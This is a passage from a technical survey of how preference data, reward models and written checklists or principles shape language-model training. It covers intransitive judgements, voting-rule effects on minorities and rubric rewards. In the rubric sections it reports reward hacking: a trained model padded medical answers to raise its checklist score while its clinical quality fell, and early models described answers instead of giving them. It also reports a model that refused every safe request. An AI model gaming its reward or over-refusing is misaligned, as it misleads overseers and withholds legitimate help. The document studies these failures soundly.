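When a judge compares each pair once, random error alone can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, preferring A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 84.5%, produces one in 15%. If the judge's preferences are truly cyclic, with each option beating the next 70% of the time, a cycle appears in only 37% of triples.

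When language models act as judges, their rates of inconsistent triples mostly fall in the range that error could explain. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that 4% to 8% of triples were inconsistent for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The GPT-3.5-Turbo rate is close to what coin tossing would produce. Part of the inconsistency came from a bias towards answers in a particular position. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B.

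People's choices are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every choice is equally reliable, each has an 80% chance of matching the person's usual preference. Someone with a consistent ranking who departed from it in 20% of comparisons would still produce cycles in 16% of triples.

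Repeating each comparison many times shows whether cyclic choices come from random error or a true cycle in preferences, because errors average out and a true cycle remains. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people chose 15 times between each pair of five artworks, brands or gambles. Most of them, including everyone with ventromedial frontal damage, made choices that fit a transitive ranking with some random error. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. These choices are simpler than judging two long answers, where accuracy, tone and length can favor different answers.

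Pooling people is a third source of cycles. If a third of them rank A first, then B, then C, a third rank B, C, A, and a third rank C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, although nobody's own preferences cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three results, so pooled rankings can't make the three win rates add up to more than 200%. The win rates in the 70% cycle add up to 210%, so if everyone answers from fixed preferences, at least a tenth of them must have cyclic preferences.

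Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”*, recommend two tests instead of a raw count of cycles. The first checks whether a mixture of consistent rankings could produce the table of pairwise choices, and the second checks whether the majority choices fit a single ranking.

For language models, repeated comparisons reveal structure beyond noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models about every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, with four wordings and both orders of presentation. In every model and task, they found more violations of strong stochastic transitivity than one noisy score per item could produce under any curve relating scores to choices, even with the wording and order fixed. The average excess ranged from almost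 nothing to about 9 percentage points.

The excess also appeared on factual questions, so it isn't always a matter of values. When comparing the populations of US cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes ranked Denver third out of 50 and more often 41st. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, in which case its cycles would come from pooling those rankings. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did.

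*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) offers another sign of structure. In three models' judgements about who should get housing or emergency care first, the share of triples that cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) stayed constant as the number of cases grew. If Bradley–Terry scores were equally spaced, that share would fall as the inverse square of the number of items, because distant items would almost never be confused. But the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, and a random sample has the same expected share of cycles whatever causes them. The result therefore shows that equal spacing describes these cases poorly, but it doesn't show that the cycles are genuine.

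### Why scores are often good enough

Cycles on individual prompts tend to cancel out when a developer averages over many prompts to get an overall ranking. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 language models once they averaged the judge's preferences over all prompts and both orders of presentation. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a full tournament also reduced the harm from inconsistent judgements. The resulting ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% when models were ranked by their win rate against one fixed opponent.

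Judges that rate each answer separately also seem to lose little. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested methods that compare the distributions of ratings for two answers. These methods can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but they produced very few compared with methods that judge pairs directly.

Some developers therefore choose to keep the Bradley–Terry model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats it as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. Before training, its developers look for clusters of inconsistent comparisons and correct or down-weight those that contradict a reward model checked against human judgements. This is sensible if the intransitive preferences are mostly mistakes, but if some are genuine, the procedure removes the evidence that a single score doesn't fit them.

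Scores also do the least harm where cycles are most common. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles most often when the three models it judged were closely matched. Preferences between similar answers are usually weak, and replacing a weak cycle with scores loses little information. If each preference in a cycle is 55%, the remainder is 0.20, and any answer still wins 45% of the time against its strongest rival. Scores lose more when the preferences in a cycle are strong. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so any set of scores gets at least one of the three choices wrong.

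## Many people's preferences replaced by one reward

Even if each person scores every answer consistently, a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can give the higher score to the answer that is worse for people on average.

Suppose 60% of people find answer A better than B by 0.2, while the other 40% find it worse by 2. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68. If everyone reports their preference without error, A wins 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward then puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so a system trained on it gives A, with a regret of 0.68 per person.

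### Why noisy answers help

Now suppose people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. The 60% who slightly prefer A choose it 55% of the time, and the 40% who strongly prefer B choose A 12% of the time. A wins 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 38% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is higher for B.

When people choose between two options without error, each choice shows only which option the person prefers, so a gap of 0.2 in how much they value the options looks the same as a gap of 2. When choices are noisy, people are more likely to pick the option they prefer if the gap is larger, so the overall win rate reflects how much people care as well as how many are on each side. This works even if each person chooses only once.

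It works imperfectly, because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. If every gap in the example were ten times larger, B would be better by 6.8 on average, but A would win 53% of comparisons and the fit would again rank A first.

It also assumes everyone is equally careful. If the 40% actually preferred B by only 0.2 but answered ten times as precisely as the others, the data would be identical. The fit would still pick B, although A would be better on average by 0.04.

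### A vote that nobody called

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is answering or which instructions they received. They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule equivalent to ranking each answer by its average win rate against the others.

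The proof uses the fact that, once changing any one score no longer lowers the training loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate. The proof requires that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

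*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Over all pairs, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward, even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that adding options similar to existing ones can change a Borda winner in the same way.

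The three people who like blue can also get their way by lying. If they claim to prefer green to red, blue still has 6 wins, but red drops to 4 and green rises to 5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which no one gains by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random.

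Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how the Borda count could harm a minority. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The poorer students, who need the grant to afford college, lose far more than the others gain.

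The Borda count ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. But in general, no method can recover even the order of average values from error-free comparisons. In the opening example, A wins 60% of comparisons whether the 40% who prefer B do so by 0.1 or by 100.

### A distribution instead of a score

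Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores. In the simpler of their two versions, answer A has a mean m(A) and a spread s(A), and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. Training fits the means and spreads to ordinary anonymous comparisons. The share of the total variance that comes from differences between the means, called r², then shows how much hidden context matters. An r² near 1 means that it matters little.

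In the dataset used to test this method, half the labels mark the more helpful response and the other half mark the less harmful one. The reward model isn't given the criterion behind each label. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected the mixture without that information.

The next test used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one unsafe one.

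| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, ranked by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model's improvement comes from ranking responses by the lowest 1% of the distribution. Ranking them by the mean of the same distribution did worse than using a single score. Ranking by the lowest 1% penalises responses that one kind of labeller would reject, which makes sense for safety. But in the college example, it could also penalise the Pell Grant advice, because opinions about that advice differ too.

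### How bad can the average get?

Computer scientists who study voting measure this kind of loss with a ratio called distortion. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to language models. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and define a policy's welfare as the average value people get from its answers. A method's distortion is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case over all populations.

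People answer with Bradley–Terry noise of equal precision κ, so the chance of preferring x to y is σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the person's value for an answer. If κ is 4.6, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (κ/2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)),

which is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.34 at κ = 4.6 and 5.0 at κ = 10.

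| Method | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near a starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, or direct preference optimisation | At most D²; at least about κ when κ is large | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same distortion as reward-model training here because the analysis covers one prompt at a time and allows the policy to assign any probability to each answer.

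The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. For any two values between 0 and 1,

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ t·u(x) − c·u(y),

where t = κ/4 is the slope of the curve at its steepest point and c = σ(κ) − 1/2 is the advantage that the largest possible gap gives. The inequality holds because the curve bends: it lies below its steepest tangent when x is better, and below a straight line of slope c when y is better. Since c is never larger than t, one inequality covers both cases.

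The right-hand side is linear in the values, so averaging over people replaces each u with welfare W. A Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Therefore

0 ≤ t·W(Nash) − c·W(best),

which rearranges to W(best)/W(Nash) ≤ t/c = D. The answer with the highest reward only has the best average win rate and may lose to the best answer. The proof for reward models therefore has to use the inequality twice, which gives D².

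No method can beat D for every population when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose κ = 4.6, and 2.3% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the comparisons can't be used to identify a. Answer a has a welfare of 0.023, and every other answer has 0.0098. The ratio is 2.34, but the regret is only about 0.013, so a high distortion can mean a small loss when every answer has low welfare.

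### When training cannot reach the best answer

The exponential growth comes from the way a reward model handles answers that people rarely compare with each other. Suppose κ is 4.6 and there are three answers:

- 96% of people value a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1.
- 4% of people value b at 1 and the others at 0.

People choose answer a over answer b 70% of the time when they compare the two directly. But suppose a third answer, c, appears in the data a thousand times as often as either of them. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Answer a beats c in 4.6% of comparisons and b does in 4.9%, so b gets the higher score.

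This does no harm if the system can give c. But if the starting model almost never gives c, and the penalty for moving away from that model is strong enough, training can only choose between a and b. It favours b, whose welfare is 0.04, over a, whose welfare is 0.21. In a similar example with κ = 10, the welfare of a is 500 times that of b. Nash learning favours a because it compares the allowed policies with each other.

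Gölz and colleagues also construct cases where correlations in the pairs people see cause distortion without limit. They warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same kind of model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked systems more often.

### What a minority loses

High average welfare can still leave some groups badly off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a single reward replaces its own. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls. This result, which they call an impossibility result, compares the shared model with one trained for that group alone. Any model that gives everyone the same answers can do worse than the group's own model, so the bound doesn't show that a better way of combining preferences would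 help.

Their experiments show more directly what happens to the reward model. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between the groups.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

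Even with a 2:1 majority, the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. As the majority's share rose further, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for the majority and almost seven for the minority.

### Rules that a fair vote should follow

Social choice theory judges voting rules by axioms, an approach that *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward fitting against two such axioms. Under Pareto optimality, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the reward must score the preferred answer higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some ranking that the reward model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the reward must produce that ranking.

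They study linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting one with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide range of other convex losses, can violate both axioms. Suppose each answer has two features:

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 2 | 1 |
| Long, with a small correction | 2 | 1.01 |

Everyone values accuracy. Sixty percent of people also like detail, while the other 40% dislike it so much that they rank the vague answer first. If people compare every pair equally often and without error, the best-fitting reward gives detail a weight of 0.29 and accuracy a weight of −0.07. It therefore ranks the long answer above its corrected version, which nobody does. It will also penalise accuracy in new answers.

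The weight on accuracy is negative because the same 60–40 split applies to every pair except the two long answers. Matching that split everywhere would require equal reward gaps, but the gap between long and vague has to be the sum of the gaps between long and medium and between medium and vague. Because there are two long answers, the gap between long and medium counts twice, so the fit makes the gap between medium and vague the smaller of the two. The weight on accuracy is the gap between medium and vague minus the gap between long and medium.

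A model that could give each answer any score would match unanimous preferences, though it could still contradict majorities, as it did with the colours. Ge and colleagues also design a linear rule that satisfies both axioms, based on how many rivals each answer beats by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead relaxes the linear model and examines what is lost by imposing the axioms.

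Majority consistency is the less compelling of the two axioms, because a reward that contradicts everyone is hard to defend, while overruling a majority can be right. In the opening example with error-free answers, following the majority causes the loss of 0.68. An owner who wants high average welfare should not insist on majority consistency, but one who thinks strength of preference shouldn't count may well want it.

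### Why practice often does better

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asks why training on human feedback works so well if it breaks these axioms. It points out that developers usually have only one person label each pair of answers. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer that beats all its rivals wins every recorded comparison and gets the highest score. When several people label a pair, the paper recommends training on the majority's choice instead of the split in votes.

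The argument is correct about the recorded answers, but one person's answer is weak evidence of what the majority prefers. In the colour example, suppose a different random person labels each pair. Red always beats green, and blue beats each of the other two 60% of the time. Blue then ranks first in 36% of datasets and red in 40%, while the remaining 24% contain a cycle. The theorem guarantees that the reward matches the recorded answers when there is no cycle, but it doesn't guarantee that those answers match the majority's preferences.

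A simpler explanation is that people often agree. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that this kind of training is effective when the goal is well defined and stays the same after training. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) quantifies the effect of agreement for Nash-type policies. It compares the average value people would get from their personal favourites with the average value of the best shared policy. With unlimited data, the welfare loss is at most D − 1 times that difference, where D is the distortion bound before agreement is taken into account. At κ = 4.6, D is 2.34, so if the two averages are 0.80 and 0.78, the loss is at most 0.027 and the distortion bound falls to 1.04.

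### Keeping people apart

Richer formats keep some of the differences that a single reward averages away, but most of them need more information about who is answering.

| Format | What it recovers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | The order of average win rates | Anonymous comparisons |
| A distribution of scores per answer | How much opinions differ, but not who holds them | Anonymous comparisons |
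| One reward per group | Each group's preferences | Several comparisons per person, linked to that person |
| Shared objectives with group weights | What groups disagree about | Comparisons on each objective, and group labels |
| One policy that depends on group membership | Good answers for each listed group | One comparison per person, and their groups in training and use |

The distribution is the easiest to adopt because it works with existing data. But it treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can't record that the people who love A are the ones who hate B. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also argues for a distribution of rewards, but because a reward model's scores can be uncertain. More data would reduce that uncertainty but not the disagreement between people.

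To learn one reward per group, Chakraborty and colleagues start with a guess at each group's reward. They assign every person to the reward that best explains their choices, refit each reward to the people assigned to it, and repeat. With two simulated groups, four rounds were enough to sort everyone correctly. They then trained one model to do as well as possible for the worse-off group. On one dataset, it beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward, learned from data with a 10:1 ratio between the groups, won 55% and 45% of the time. The researchers set the number of groups to two in advance, and real people may not divide so neatly into groups.

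If groups want the same things but to different degrees, a small set of shared rewards is enough. Xiong and Singh use the same rewards for every group, covering objectives such as harmlessness and humour, but let each group weight them differently. They estimate the weights from how often people give each objective as the reason for their preference. They can then optimise a single model to meet every group's target, or to minimise a combined measure of how far it falls short of each.

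Brodkey and colleagues train a policy without a reward, and it can give different groups different answers. The groups may overlap, so one person can be both a parent and a coffee expert. They prove that, as data accumulate, the distortion for every listed group falls to at most D. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

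One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one error-free comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with Nash learning using one policy for everyone, and 1.12 with a policy that served the coffees at random. Compared with the random policy, the shared Nash policy raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups. There is no theoretical guarantee for error-free answers, so all three results are far better than the worst case. But the test covered only four coffees and a fairly mild kind of disagreement, so it is weak evidence about contested moral or political questions.

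Knowing each group's reward exactly doesn't settle which answer to give when everyone must get the same one. With a separate reward for each group in the opening example, we would know that A is 0.2 better than B for 60% of people and 2 worse for the rest. Maximising average welfare or protecting the group that would lose most leads to B, while a majority vote leads to A.

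## Comparisons replaced by written principles and checklists

Comparisons record what people chose, but not why. Someone who picks an answer for its accuracy and someone who picks it for its brevity leave the same record. In a written format, people state their criteria in ordinary language, and a judge, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets them.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) uses one general list of principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles drawn at random from the list. Then a judge model picks whichever of two answers better follows a random principle, and developers train on these choices as they would on human comparisons. Checklists replace the comparisons with a direct score for each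 answer.

### Scoring an answer against a checklist

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write a separate checklist for each prompt. As with the coffee robot's checklist, a judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria for avoiding pitfalls 0.9.

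One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because rapid correction is risky. One answer might correctly calculate 780 and recommend giving all of it, while another might just say "about 150".

| Criterion | Weight | "Give all 780", with working | "About 150" |
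|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps, before noting the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |
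| Score | | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The dangerous answer scores higher, but it never mentions a lower dose, so a stricter judge would answer no to the fourth criterion. Its score would then fall to 0.32, below the other answer's.

### When criteria interact

Some wishes defeat a weighted sum whatever the weights. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its tone matches the user's and 0 otherwise. A general checklist has two criteria, "the answer is formal" and "the user is formal", and the four combinations are equally likely. With weights a and b and a constant c, the scores are:

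- a + b + c if both are formal
- c if neither is
- a + c if only the answer is
- b + c if only the user is

The first two scores should add up to 2 and the last two to 0, but both pairs add up to a + b + 2c. The four errors therefore total at least 2, whatever the weights. The least-squares fit scores every case 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 each time. The two-door house failed for the same reason.

In training, the criterion about the user adds the same amount to every answer that user could get, so it can't affect which answer scores highest. Any positive weight on formality makes the system formal with everyone, which is wrong for half the users. Adding criteria that each concern only the answer or only the user doesn't help, but a single criterion, "the answer's tone matches the user's", solves the problem. A separate checklist for each prompt also works, because its author already knows the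 user's tone.

Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and a checklist might need a separate score for each. The single criterion "the answer is good" can express any preference, but only because it leaves the whole decision to the judge. The preferences a checklist can express therefore depend on which criteria its author may write and how the judge interprets them.

Developers do use criteria that combine several requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes 130,000 generated checklists that all include the same item, given the maximum weight. This item requires the answer to stay on topic and match the context, including its level of formality. The developers added it because early models sometimes earned points by describing the answer instead of giving it.

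In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem at OpenAI, because refusing is right for some requests and wrong for others. They used different features for requests the model should refuse firmly, refuse gently or answer. They also multiplied a grader's probabilities for simple statements, such as "refuses" and "is judgmental", to get probabilities for classes such as "ideal".

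### Easy points for a missed decision

The bicarbonate checklist has a different problem, which better weights could fix. If recommending about 150 had a weight above 4.3, the combined weight of the other criteria, no answer without it could outrank one with it. Perfect optimisation would do no harm under any positive weights, because an answer that meets every criterion gets the top score. But real training is imperfect, and it can produce answers that meet the easiest criteria first.

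In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical checklists whose items were combined in a weighted sum. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The model's checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the agreed criteria for the case.

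The researchers could see the incentive before training. When they edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, meeting one raises the expected score by the group's weight times the probability that the answer meets all the others in the group. If there are two others, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is only 9% of the group's weight. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. The full method also gives no credit for a group if the answer does something specified as unacceptable, such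 as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

A language model, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria. The damage was also not universal, since in writing and dialogue two judges who saw no checklist preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Other results suggest that how scores are combined matters little. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgements fixed and found no consistent gain from changing the weights or adding a hierarchy. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% on HealthBench with importance labels and 38.8% without them.

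These results are inconclusive. *From Structure to Validity* tested how well checklists evaluate answers, not how a model behaves when trained to score well on them. Gunjal and colleagues measured success by HealthBench's checklist score, which rose in the other experiment while the answers got worse.

### From rules to trained models

Mu and colleagues compared two ways of turning the same safety rules into training. In one, people who knew the rules rated answers, and developers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. In the other, a language model graded simple statements about each answer, and a weighted sum of the grades was added to a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Human evaluators then judged the trained models:

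| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Answers safe requests | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Comparisons based on the rules | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules graded directly | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Translating the rules into comparisons lost part of their meaning. After the first attempt, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the comparisons included too few refusals ranked low. Direct grading needed only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. But it needed a capable grader, since accuracy on these labels ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

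Giving a judge a checklist can also work better than just asking it for an overall mark. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, a model trained on marks from 1 to 10 scored 23.9% on HealthBench. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and showing it a checklist based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Checklists written by physicians gave 34.8%. In every checklist version of this test, the judge read the whole list and gave a single mark, so it decided how to combine the criteria.

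*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tests checklists against reward models fitted to comparisons. Training on checklists improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. Skywork gave the larger gain on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

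Yet the checklists were worse than Skywork at predicting which answer people had preferred. On RewardBench, they picked the preferred answer in 88.5% of reasoning comparisons and 71.4% of safety comparisons, while Skywork did so in 98.1% and 93.0%. A format's accuracy on existing comparisons is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model trained on that format will follow instructions.

### From comparisons back to rules

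Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, translate in the other direction. Given a set of comparisons, they look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible:

1. Ask a model for principles that would explain each choice.
2. Group similar principles.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Ask a model which answer each principle favours in every comparison, and count the matches with people's choices.
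5. Keep the principles with the most matches minus mismatches.

They tested this on AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels without any principles, so reversing the labels gave a more informative test. With principles learned from 65 reversed comparisons, its agreement with the reversed labels on 65 others rose from 27% to 66%. With 324 comparisons in each set, it rose from 34% to 61%. In the smaller test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance when given the same principles.

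The principles captured the direction of the preferences but lost some detail. Reversing all of GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 73% of the labels in the smaller test, more than GPT-4o matched when given the principles. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them necessarily gives the reasons people actually had.

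A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same principles in different ways across three datasets and six models. A language model that read the whole list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, and a majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised the language model's figure to 65.5%, the majority vote's to 64.6%, and agreement between them to 78%.

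A decision tree can express any way of combining the principles' votes, but the tree may have to be very large. Clifford and colleagues prove that an exact majority vote among 31 principles needs a tree with at least 32,768 endpoints, while a fixed order of priority needs only 63. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rank the principles by priority, even when counting votes would fit people's choices better.

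A checklist's level of detail also matters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general, human-written checklists predicted preferences between research reports barely better than chance, while checklists generated for each question did much better. But specific criteria can also mislead. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used checklists it had written itself.

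### The part of a rule that lies in the judge

Unlike a reward function, a written rule can rank policies differently depending on who reads it. In terms Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics, the text is only the form of the goal, and its meaning also depends on the judge.

He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85%. However, unanimity is a demanding test, since five judges who each independently gave a particular answer 90% of the time would still disagree in 41% of cases.

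Longer documents leave room for interpretation too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge answers against OpenAI's complete published specification for its models' behaviour. Any two models agreed about 70% of the time on whether an answer complied. The scenarios were designed to set two values against each other, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

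Some of the disagreement between models is random. In Clifford and colleagues' tests, two different models made the same choice about which answer a principle favoured about 73% of the time, but a single model asked twice made the same choice only 81% of the time.

He et al. tried two methods from law for making judgements more consistent. The first is to rewrite a rule until judges with different styles of interpretation agree on it. The second keeps the rule but has every judge use the same style, such as reading the words narrowly or following their broad purpose. Both improved consistency, though which instructions about style helped depended on the rule.

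Judges can interpret a rule consistently and still all be wrong. Instructions for interpreting the rule also need interpreting, a point that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Sometimes there is no single right reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", although the word has several reasonable meanings.

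Concrete cases can reveal such differences before training. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about whether specific actions comply with it. It also uses a model to invent scenarios that satisfy one version of a policy but violate another, which could show drafters the effect of rewording it.

### Rules that people can debate and edit

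People can argue about a written rule before any model is trained on it. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 US adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some proposals conflicted, as He and colleagues point out. One was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A reward fitted to everyone's comparisons would have averaged over this conflict and hidden it. The written proposals made it visible, although the developers still had to decide which ones to keep.

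Rules are also easier to update than comparisons. When Mu and colleagues added their current rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the resulting chatbot was safer and refused fewer harmless requests, and no one had to relabel the old data.

Writing down the principles behind existing comparisons can expose preferences that nobody intended. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "choose the answer with a numbered list" matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices where it applied. A developer who doesn't want this preference can delete the principle, but the judge may still favour numbered lists.

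## What a learner ends up with when its format is wrong

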